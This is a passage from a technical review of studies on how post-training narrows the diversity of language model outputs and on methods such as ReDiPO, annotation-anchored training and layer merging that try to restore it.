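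They reduced each answer to its set of distinct word stems, ignoring common words, and measured the similarity of two answers as the number of stems in both divided by the number in either. GPT-4 rated helpfulness from 1 to 5.

| Prompts | Model | Helpfulness | Overlap | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controversial questions | Base | 2.21 | 0.17 | 37 |
| | Base with examples | 4.00 | 0.23 | 203 |
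| | Chat | 4.78 | 0.36 | 412 |
| Open-ended requests | Base | 3.08 | 0.11 | 149 |
| | Base with examples | 4.34 | 0.24 | 261 |
| | Chat | 4.94 | 0.34 | 552 |

The chat model's answers overlap with one another two to three times as much as the base model's. But adding three examples to the base model's prompt produces about a third of that increase on the controversial questions and more than half on the open-ended requests. Some of the measured loss therefore comes from getting the model to answer the question at all.

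Longer answers can also raise the overlap. If a topic has 500 relevant stems and each answer uses a random selection of them, two answers with 20 stems each would have an overlap of about 0.02, and two with 180 each about 0.22. Length can't explain all of the overlap, though, since GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged only 98 words on the controversial questions and had the highest overlap of any model, at 0.45.

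#### What the chat model left out

To test whether the chat model had dropped anything useful, Lake and colleagues mainly compared each chat answer with five base-model answers to the same open-ended request. GPT-4 rated how helpful each base answer was and how fully the chat answer covered its information. The base answers with the most content missing from the chat answer tended to be unhelpful. Word overlap between the two models' answers showed the same pattern.

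GPT-4 labelled each answer to the controversial questions "yes", "no", "both" or "other". Most base-model answers took a side, while the chat model was much more likely to present both sides. Its five answers to a question also agreed with one another more often. The researchers describe this as a shift from distributional pluralism, in which different answers express different views, to Overton pluralism, in which a single answer covers a range of views.

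In the weekend example, if a tuned model C lists all eight activities in every answer, its variety of content, H(S), falls from 3 bits to 0 because every answer now means the same thing. A per-prompt measure will report a complete collapse, even though someone who asks once gets eight ideas instead of one. A study would have to count the ideas inside each answer, as well as compare whole answers, to detect this.

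This explanation works for advice and for questions with several sides, but not for stories, because a short story can't follow eight plots at once.

The coverage test has weaknesses too. Many of the base model's answers were poor, so there were few good ones to lose. GPT-4 might also rate an unusual but reasonable opinion as unhelpful, which would hide the kind of loss that critics of tuning worry about. Since Llama 2 Chat went through both SFT and preference tuning, the comparison can't separate their effects.

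Lake and colleagues used separate lexical and semantic measures for coverage, but they measured the original drop in diversity mainly by word overlap. For the drop in diversity of content, their only measure was the four labels on the controversial questions. They acknowledge that word overlap and GPT-4's judgements are imperfect, and say that a more reliable representation of meaning would make their findings more precise.

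They also found that the base model could imitate the chat model. When its prompt included a summary of a chat answer to an open-ended request, the closest of its five attempts overlapped with that answer by 0.33 on average, about as much as two chat answers to the same request overlap with each other (0.34). This suggests that tuning mostly favours answers the base model could already give. It doesn't show that the chat model can still give the range of good answers the base model could.

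### How quality weighting changes the ranking

Shypula and colleagues give poor stories less weight instead of checking what was lost. Their measure, effective semantic diversity, counts quality twice, once for each story in a pair. The table shows how much this weighting matters for the Llama 3.1 8B family with the bare prompt. The middle rows multiply the average scores, and all values are on a scale from 0 to 1.

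| | Base | Tülu 3 SFT | Tülu 3 (PPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 0.32 | 0.59 | 0.91 |
| Judged diversity | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Diversity × quality | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.23 |
| Diversity × quality² | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Reported effective semantic diversity | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.19 |

Without weighting for quality, the base model has by far the most varied stories of the three. If quality counts once, the base and PPO models practically tie. If it counts twice, the PPO model's score is nearly three times the base model's. The rows use the same stories and differ only in the penalty for poor quality.

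The squared version rises whenever quality grows by a factor of more than √(old diversity / new diversity). From the base model to PPO, that threshold is about 1.7, so any PPO quality above 0.54 would have raised the score. From SFT to PPO, the break-even quality is 0.91, almost exactly what the PPO model reached, so the weighted score hardly changes after SFT.

The products only approximate the reported scores, because an average of products differs from a product of averages. If stories have a quality of 0.1 on half the prompts and 0.5 on the other half, the average quality is 0.3, and its square is 0.09. But the average of the two squares is (0.01 + 0.25)/2, or 0.13. Uneven quality across prompts could explain why the base model's reported score is higher than the rough product.

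Quality and difference can also be related within a set of pairs. The PPO model's reported score of 0.19 is slightly below the product of its average quality and average difference (0.20), which suggests that its better pairs of stories tended to be more alike.

Counting quality twice makes sense if quality is the probability that a story is usable, because the weighted score is then roughly the chance that two randomly chosen stories are both usable and different. But the judge's ratings aren't probabilities (a rating of 0.32 doesn't mean that a third of the stories are usable), so squaring quality is a choice about how heavily to penalize weak writing. A model that writes very different mediocre stories can also get the same weighted score as one that writes very similar good ones.

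#### Stories of similar quality

Comparing models whose stories received similar quality ratings removes the need to choose weights. Shypula and colleagues' raw scores allow two such comparisons among the large models, again with the bare prompt.

| Model | Quality | Judged diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 2 70B SFT | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Tülu 2 70B DPO | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| Tülu 3 70B SFT | 0.68 | 0.57 |
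| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 0.69 | 0.29 |

DPO made the Tülu 2 model's stories only slightly better but reduced their judged diversity by about a seventh. Meta's preference-tuned model and the Tülu 3 SFT model share a base model and have almost the same quality, but Meta's model has only half the diversity. Better quality can't explain these gaps, so at least part of the loss of diversity in stories seems to be real.

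The second comparison is less certain because different developers tuned the two models. An average of 0.69 could also come from a mixture of excellent stories and complete failures. A better test would compare only the stories from both models that are above a fixed quality.

### Only the programs that run

Shypula and colleagues discarded every generated program that failed to run and then compared preference-tuned models with SFT models again.

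They used their pairwise score here, because the share of different behaviours falls as a set of programs grows. Suppose that a model has ten equally likely behaviours. Ten valid programs will show about 6.5 of them on average, or 65% of the number of programs. Thirty will show about 9.6, or only 32%. A model that writes more valid programs would look more repetitive even if its range of behaviours were the same. The pairwise score avoids this, because the chance that two random programs behave differently is 90% in both cases. (That score treats a working program and a crashing one as different, but no such pairs remain after filtering.)

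The table gives the change from SFT to preference-tuned models as Cohen's d. An asterisk marks a difference that was not statistically significant.

| Measure | All programs | Valid programs only |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic diversity | 0.77 | −1.31 |
| Syntactic diversity | −1.30 | −0.32* |
| Lexical diversity | −0.83 | −0.05* |
| Embeddings (CodeBERTScore) | −1.86 | −1.39 |

When all programs are included, form becomes less varied and working behaviour becomes more varied. Among valid programs alone, behaviour becomes less varied and form shows no clear change. The strongest evidence that wording narrows more than content therefore reverses when invalid programs are removed. The drop in behavioural variety is even larger for the models tuned with reinforcement learning (−3.12), again with no significant change in form.

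Both results can be true of the same programs. Suppose an SFT model and a tuned model each write 32 programs. The SFT model writes 8 valid programs, which all behave differently, and the tuned model writes 20 valid programs with 12 different behaviours. The tuned model gives more distinct behaviours, but 8 of its valid programs are repeats. Someone with a fixed number of attempts benefits from the tuned model, though someone who can keep sampling until there are enough valid programs might do better with the SFT model.

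The filtered result also suggests that much of the SFT models' extra variety of form was in programs that didn't work. That isn't certain for structure, because an effect of −0.32 could be a modest fall that 21 pairs of models were too few to confirm. Filtering may also change the mix of tasks. If a weaker model's valid programs come mostly from easy tasks, the comparison is partly between different tasks. The filtered comparison also starts from SFT, so it can't show what changed between the base model and SFT.

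### Only the correct answers

A program can run and still give the wrong answer. Karouzos and colleagues applied a stricter filter, correctness, to Olmo 3's answers on six tasks where a computer can check them. They measured the embedding distance among all 16 answers to a prompt, then among only the correct ones when there were at least two.

More accurate answers can reduce the overall distance without any narrowing among the correct ones. If p is the share of correct answers, the average distance is approximately

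D = p² × D(correct, correct) + 2p(1 − p) × D(correct, wrong) + (1 − p)² × D(wrong, wrong).

Suppose the three distances are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The average is 0.20 if half the answers are correct and 0.12 if 90% are correct. That is a 40% drop, although the correct answers are as varied as before.

To separate this effect from real narrowing, the researchers calculated how much of the loss persists among correct answers:

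share that persists = fall in distance among correct answers / fall in distance among all answers

On GSM8K, for example, the distance among all answers falls from 0.172 for the base model to 0.051 for the final Think model, a drop of 0.121. Among correct answers it falls from 0.135 to 0.050, a drop of 0.085, which is 70% of the drop among all answers.

That is higher than the range Karouzos and colleagues report for mathematics. Their average scores give higher shares on other tasks as well:

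| Task | Share reported | Share calculated from the average scores |
|---|---|---|
| Following format instructions (IFEval) | 83% | 91–95% |
| Mathematics (three tasks) | 57–64% | 60–71% |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 38% | 62–65% |
| Short programs (HumanEval) | under 10% | about 10% (Instruct) |

The right-hand column uses the final Think and Instruct models, except on HumanEval. The researchers may have calculated their shares prompt by prompt or over a different set of models, which could explain why the columns differ. The difference matters most for MBPP, where the calculation determines whether less or more than half of the loss is real narrowing. In both columns, most of the loss remains on IFEval and mathematics, but little remains on HumanEval.

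The HumanEval result is based on very little data. In one set of results, the base model has an accuracy of 1.6% and writes at least one correct program for only 14% of the 164 problems. At most 23 problems could then have the two correct programs that the method needs, and these are probably the easiest. Another set of results gives an accuracy of 18%, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

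#### What narrows among correct answers

All correct answers to a mathematics problem reach the same result, so any distance between their embeddings comes from the method or the wording. Karouzos and colleagues interpret this distance as a difference in solution strategy. But Lee and colleagues found that rewording a solution can change its embedding more than changing the method does, so some of the "genuine" narrowing in mathematics could be in phrasing. The decomposition uses only embedding scores, so it can't show whether this is the case. Including EAD for the correct answers would at least have shown whether their vocabulary narrowed too.

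For programs, the researchers also measured structure. These are the Jaccard distances between syntax trees of correct MBPP programs, where a higher number means more varied structure:

| Stage | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| After SFT | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| After DPO | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.59 | 0.69 |

Code structure narrows a great deal from the base model to SFT, but later training doesn't narrow it further, and DPO even raises the structural distance in both models. Similarly, Shypula and colleagues found that preference tuning after SFT had no significant effect on structure among valid programs. The two studies used different models and filters, and both suggest that preference tuning itself does little to make code structure more uniform once failures are removed.

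Karouzos and colleagues argue that Think's correct programs are unusually alike, but they compare scores from two different benchmarks. They set Think's score of 0.53 on HumanEval against a score of 0.89 for less heavily tuned models on MBPP. The base model scores 0.59 on HumanEval, so the gap there is small.

### Tasks without a correct answer

The decomposition leaves out nine of the study's 15 tasks, including stories, summaries and conversations on contested topics. Most of these have no correct answer to check outputs against, and they include the tasks where people are most likely to want variety.

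IFEval comes closest to an open-ended task, but its filter is weak. An answer counts as correct if it follows format instructions, such as a word limit, even if its content is dull or confused. Removing incorrect answers lowers the base model's embedding distance only from 0.35 to 0.33. Many poor answers probably remain, so some of the 83% that Karouzos and colleagues call genuine narrowing may be useful removal of bad content.

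They write that their results resolve the tension between seeing the loss as harmful and seeing it as quality control, the view they cite from Lake and colleagues. They argue that each view is right to an extent that depends on the task. Their results support this well for tasks with checkable answers. But Lake and colleagues' argument was about open-ended questions, where a tuned model can combine several views in one answer, and none of the six tasks tests this.

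The PRISM conversations on contested topics would have been a better place to test it. Embedding distance there falls steeply in both Think and Instruct. Users may have lost little if each tuned answer now presents several views, but they have lost a lot if every answer presents the same single view. Labelling the views in every answer, as Lake and colleagues did for their controversial questions, would help distinguish these cases.

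## What follows if content, or only style, has narrowed

Whether a user can get more ideas from a tuned model by drawing more answers depends on whether tuning has narrowed the model's content or only its wording. The invented model A, which lost only variety in wording, still suggests eight activities equally often, so sixteen of its answers contain an average of 8 × (1 − (7/8)¹⁶), or about 7.1, different activities. Sixteen answers from model B contain only one activity, because it suggests hiking every time.

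Real models are rarely as extreme as model B. Suppose a model suggests hiking 93% of the time and each of the other seven activities 1% of the time. Sixteen answers then contain about two different activities on average, and it takes about 200 answers to reach an average of 7.1. Content has narrowed a great deal, but the model still occasionally suggests the other activities, so further training or a change to the model might make them common again.

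### Voting over sixteen answers

In majority voting, software draws several answers to a question and keeps the most common final result. This helps if the model's mistakes differ from sample to sample while the right answer recurs. Karouzos and colleagues tried it with 16 answers per problem on GSM8K:

| Olmo 3 model | Accuracy with one answer | Gain from voting, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
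| Base | 56% | 24 |
| RL-Zero | 50–61% | 22–26 |
| Think | 93% | 0.4 |

They attribute Think's tiny gain to its near-identical correct answers, which add no independent information.

High accuracy would keep the gain from voting small in any case. A model that is right 93% of the time can gain at most 7 points, and the real limit is lower because a vote can't pick an answer that none of the 16 samples gave. For every model in the study, at least one of the 16 samples was right on 94% to 97% of the problems. Think could therefore gain only 1 to 4 points, while the base model could gain 38 to 41. The base model's 24-point gain was about 60% of its possible gain, and Think's 0.4-point gain was between 10% and 40%. The two models still differ by this measure, but much less than in raw points.

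Voting also counts only final answers, regardless of how the model reached them. If Think solved every problem by five different methods, all five would give the same answer, and the gain from voting would be no larger. The gain depends on whether a model repeats its mistakes. A model that has a 93% chance of solving each problem gains almost 7 points, while one that always solves the same 93% of problems and always gives the same wrong answers to the rest gains nothing.

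Comparing models at equal accuracy avoids the ceiling. On algebra problems, Think without its reasoning and the RL-Zero model trained on mathematics both scored about 49%. Voting added 7 points for Think and 15 for RL-Zero. The final answer to an algebra problem has no style, so Think's smaller gain is evidence that the tuned model's answers vary less in content, at least in their results. But this is only one pair of models, and Think's training hadn't prepared it to answer without reasoning first. Karouzos and colleagues also found that the embedding distance among correct answers was twice as large for RL-Zero as for Think, but some of that difference could be phrasing.

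Results on programming tasks give a similar hint. On HumanEval, Think solved more problems than Instruct with a single attempt (87.7% against 81.2%), but Instruct solved more when one passing program out of 16 was enough (98.2% against 95.7%). Think's extra samples evidently repeated its failures more often, though the gap at 16 attempts was four of the 164 problems.

Repeated answers do harm when the model's most frequent answer is wrong. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, voting among repeated answers lowered the accuracy of every model. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* reports that preserving variety during preference tuning raised accuracy on difficult tasks when models were sampled repeatedly. Its method splits the penalty for moving away from the starting model into two parts, so that developers can control variety separately.

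### Rewriting the base model's ideas in the tuned model's style

Requests for ideas test the prediction more directly than mathematics does. In *Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment*, Samuel, Chang and Iyyer (2026) generated ten answers to each of 100 prompts from NoveltyBench, a benchmark of requests with many acceptable answers. A trained classifier grouped the answers that served the same purpose. The table gives the average number of groups and includes the researchers' own method, ReDiPO.

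| Model | Base | Tuned (Instruct) | Further ordinary DPO | ReDiPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 8.78 | 2.56 | 2.56 | 6.00 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 8.17 | 5.57 | 5.17 | 7.43 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.79 | 5.16 | 3.67 | 7.42 |

The tuned models scored much lower than their base models, and Qwen3-4B gave fewer than three different answers in ten attempts. If tuning had narrowed only wording, the tuned and base models should have scored about the same.

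Some of the base models' variety is useless, however. When asked to name one style of combat sport, the base version of Llama named a single sport in only five of ten answers, and four of those five were boxing. The other five answers listed several sports or said only "martial arts". So the loss of useful answers is smaller than the table suggests.

ReDiPO tries to return the base model's ideas to the tuned model without its bad habits:

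1. The base and tuned models each write 16 answers to a prompt. The tuned model rewrites the base model's answers in its own style, with instructions to keep the topic, stance and facts.
2. Filters remove unsafe answers and those that a reward model scores well below the tuned model's average.
3. Each remaining answer gets a score for how far it lies from its nearest neighbour, D(rᵢ) = 1 − max cos(E(rᵢ), E(rⱼ)), where E gives an answer's embedding and the maximum runs over all the other answers.
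4. The researchers pair answers of similar quality, mark the one with the higher D as preferred, and train the tuned model on these pairs with ordinary DPO.

After training on answers to as many as 3,500 prompts, the tuned Qwen3 model closed 55% of the gap to its base model, Olmo 3 closed 72% and Llama closed 62%. On the combat-sport prompt, Llama answered boxing four times out of ten, down from eight. It had already named judo and karate once each, and it now added wrestling and Brazilian jiu-jitsu. Llama followed format instructions less reliably, dropping from 74% to 68%, but most other quality scores held up and all three models complied with fewer harmful requests.

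The loss of content is therefore largely reversible, at least on short requests like these. The rewriting step also shows that the tuned models can express ideas they seldom produce on their own. One of the researchers checked 30 rewritten answers per model and found the topic fully intact in 24 for Llama, 21 for Olmo 3 and 15 for Qwen3. Qwen3's base answers were sometimes empty or incoherent before rewriting.

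Tests on Olmo 3 show which steps of the method matter. The method scored 5.76 when it used random pairs instead of the most different ones, barely above the tuned model's 5.57. It scored 6.64 when the base model's answers were left in their original style. Samuel and colleagues did not test the method without base-model answers, so the tuned model might have been able to supply some of the missing ideas from its own rarer answers.

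Simply asking for unusual answers worked much less well. Three instructions to be original raised the average only to 3.75 for Qwen3, 6.34 for Olmo 3 and 5.21 for Llama.

#### How different are the new monsters?

One prompt is a request for a monster and its backstory, for a game in which a child falls into a magical underground world. The tuned Qwen3 described a translucent spirit tied to a lost child in all ten responses, under six names, such as Glimmerwraith and Hollow Echo. After further DPO, all ten responses still described this kind of monster, but they counted as eight distinct answers in the researchers' comparison because the model used eight names.

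ReDiPO restored much of the variety in what the monsters are, but less in their mood. Samuel and colleagues count ten distinct kinds among its ten monsters, including a spider that lives on fading memories and a stone that was once a lost pet. But seven of the ten names still contain "Glimmer" or "Gloom", and lost children still appear in the backstories.

#### Rewarding improbable text

*Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) introduced DivPO, a similar method that also teaches a model to prefer varied answers of good quality. The paper reports more diversity than any baseline at a given level of quality. Samuel and colleagues found no gain from DivPO, with scores of 2.57, 5.23 and 4.97 for the three models.

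Their version of DivPO treated an answer as diverse if the model gave its tokens a low probability. That might fail because unusual phrasing can make a text improbable just as unusual meaning can, so an odd description of boxing can score as high as a plain description of judo. DivPO accepts other measures of diversity, so this result is more evidence against using token probability than against DivPO itself.

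Studies also disagree on whether further preference tuning narrows content. Ordinary DPO cut Llama's score from 5.16 to 3.67, but *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025) found that more preference tuning of the same Llama model did not reduce the number of functionally different answers and sometimes raised it. The two studies used different preference data and different judges to decide which answers counted as different.

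### Choosing the content before the words

Annotation-anchored training aims to prevent the loss instead of repairing it. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* first measures the loss in released Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each model wrote stories beginning "Once upon a time". A language model judge gave every story one-word labels for eight features, including genre, location, main character's name and narrative structure. The researchers then averaged the entropy of the labels over the features.

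Label entropy was lower in the tuned models than in their base models, and the gap grew with model size because larger base models wrote more varied stories while larger tuned models wrote less varied ones. Having a model brainstorm first, or write several stories at once, raised the entropy but did not close the gap. When Llama models wrote several stories at once, their entropy stayed roughly constant with size instead of falling. Larger models therefore seem able to write a wider range of stories, but after tuning they write a narrower range.

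The researchers suspected that larger models copy the narrow content of their tuning data more faithfully. To test this, they trained models on sets of about 200,000 short stories that covered 5, 14 or 48 topics. After ordinary SFT, models trained on fewer topics wrote about fewer topics. Since the number of stories stayed the same, this is good evidence that narrow examples cause narrow content, which is what Karouzos and colleagues suspected happened with Olmo 3's Think model.

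#### How the method works

The method separates the two factors in p(y) = p(s) × p(y|s) and lets tuning change only the second. During pretraining, labels such as "topic: family relationships" or "location: Baghdad" precede each passage, so the model learns to predict a wide range of them. During SFT, each example answer also has labels, but training corrects only the model's predictions of the text that follows them. When the finished model receives a prompt, it generates labels first and then an answer that matches them.

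The researchers trained models of three sizes from scratch. These are their label entropies on stories:

| Training | 0.6 billion | 1 billion | 2.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, ordinary pretraining | 8.24 | 8.47 | 8.56 |
| Ordinary SFT | 6.86 | 6.64 | 6.88 |
| Annotation-anchored | 7.87 | 7.67 | 8.30 |
| Annotation-anchored, but answering without labels | 6.26 | 6.48 | 7.01 |

The largest annotation-anchored model closed about 85% of the gap between ordinary SFT and the base model, and the smaller ones closed 73% and 56%. Accuracy on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning hardly changed.

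The last row is the best evidence on whether diversity can be recovered. The 2.5-billion-parameter model has the same weights in both cases, yet its entropy drops from 8.30 to 7.01 when it skips the labels. So a model can retain a wide range of content and still give narrow answers if it starts writing straight away, and a low diversity score may greatly understate the range it could produce.

However, this method is unlikely to help existing models because it requires labelled pretraining. When the researchers added labels only during SFT, diversity stayed close to that of ordinary SFT. Their experiments also didn't include preference tuning. *Intent Factored Generation* applies a similar idea to DPO. The model writes keywords before its answer, and the keywords and answer have separate sampling temperatures, so a developer can vary the content without making the wording more random.

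The scores are also somewhat circular, because the same Qwen model produced both the training labels, which describe features such as location and characters, and the judge's labels, which cover several of the same features. The researchers still found more variety when they instead measured embedding distance on three sets of conversational prompts, which makes it less likely that the gain exists only in the labels.

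### Putting layers of the base model back

A third approach needs no training. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and a tuned model has as many layers as its base model, so part of one can be joined to part of the other. In *Controlling the Diversity–Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models*, Sumita, Iwata and Tanaka (2026) took the first i layers from a tuned model and the rest from its base model, for every possible i. They used versions of Llama 2 and Qwen 2.5 with about 7 billion parameters. Each merged model gave ten answers to each of 500 inputs in translation, summarising, story writing and dialogue.

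They plotted lexical diversity (1 minus self-BLEU) against semantic diversity (embedding distance). The merged models did not lie on a line between the base and tuned models, as they would if both scores reflected one general loss of variety. As the share of tuned layers grew, semantic diversity mostly moved from the base model's level towards the tuned model's, while lexical diversity often rose above the levels of both. On stories, 25 of the 31 merged Llama models had more varied wording than either original model, though on dialogue only two did.

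So the scores can change separately even without further training. Sumita and colleagues suggest that lexical diversity depends more on the early layers and semantic diversity more on the later ones. To test this, they reversed the order and put the base model's layers first. Wording was then less varied at most split points (27 to 30 of the 31 in Llama 2), so the order clearly matters for wording. The evidence is weaker for content, because in both orders semantic diversity approached the base model's as the share of base layers grew, which would also happen if depth made no difference.

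The peaks in lexical diversity may not all be desirable. Combining layers from the base and tuned models can damage the text, and the resulting unusual word sequences can raise measured diversity. The researchers measured quality only for translation and summaries, not for stories, where the peaks were most common. On the two tasks they measured, Llama's quality generally improved as the share of tuned layers grew. They also gave the tuned models plain text without the usual chat format, and the tuned Qwen did worse than its base model on both tasks.

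*Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) returns selected layers of a tuned model to their state before tuning, then measures variety among correct answers only. On prompts with a known list of correct answers, entropy over the correct ones rose by 113% on average across three model families, and the number of different correct answers by 170%, while the share of answers that were correct fell by only 1.8%. Most of the regained variety must be in content, since a reworded answer doesn't count as a new answer. But the restored layers come from the base model, so the result doesn't show that the tuned model had kept this content.

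### Patterns that a diversity score misses

Each of these methods raises a particular score, and the variety it restores depends on what that score measures. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a 2026 workshop paper from the ICML machine learning conference, examined two features of stories that lexical and embedding measures don't isolate: the emotional arc (how a story's mood rises and falls) and the type of opening. Both became less varied even with training methods designed to preserve diversity.

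Their preliminary explanation is that training exploits and amplifies implicit signals in the preferences. If people slightly favour stories that begin quietly and end in hope, the reward pushes every story in that direction. Even a small difference in reward can multiply an answer's odds several times over. A diversity term can make the model vary the setting, characters and vocabulary while leaving the quiet beginning and hopeful end unchanged.

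Other evidence is consistent with tuning shifting mood in one direction. Li and colleagues compared base and tuned models from three families besides Olmo on three collections of stories. In all nine combinations, the tuned model wrote fewer sentences expressing conflict, surprise or curiosity. For Llama 3.1 8B continuing *New Yorker* stories, the share fell from 68% to 35%. This is a change in average mood rather than in the variety of arcs, and SFT may have caused part of it, but a diversity term based on topic would not prevent such a change.

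Embedding scores can also reward paraphrases. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* trains models to increase the volume that their answers' embeddings span, calculated as the determinant of the matrix of their similarities. For two answers with a cosine of c, the determinant is 1 − c², so identical answers score 0. If rewording one of them lowers the cosine to 0.9, the pair scores 0.19. If replacing it with a new idea lowers the cosine to 0.7, the pair scores 0.51. The paraphrase gets more than a third of the new idea's score and may be much easier for the model to find. The paper reports large gains in semantic diversity, but a developer can't tell from the score alone how much of such a gain is new content. In mathematics, rewarding solutions for having few words in common kept the text varied while the number of approaches fell.

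*Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) objects that embedding distance often merges separate creative dimensions into one number. It instead defines a set of story options and measures how widely the model's choices spread over them. This makes the target explicit, but a model trained on a list of settings and characters could still open every story the same way if openings aren't on the list.

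Anyone who trains on a diversity score should therefore test the model on features that the score doesn't measure. For stories, they could label the opening, emotional arc and ending of a few hundred samples from before and after training. If the embedding distance between stories has risen but the labels are as concentrated as before, training has made the stories look more different from each other without making their openings, arcs or endings more varied.
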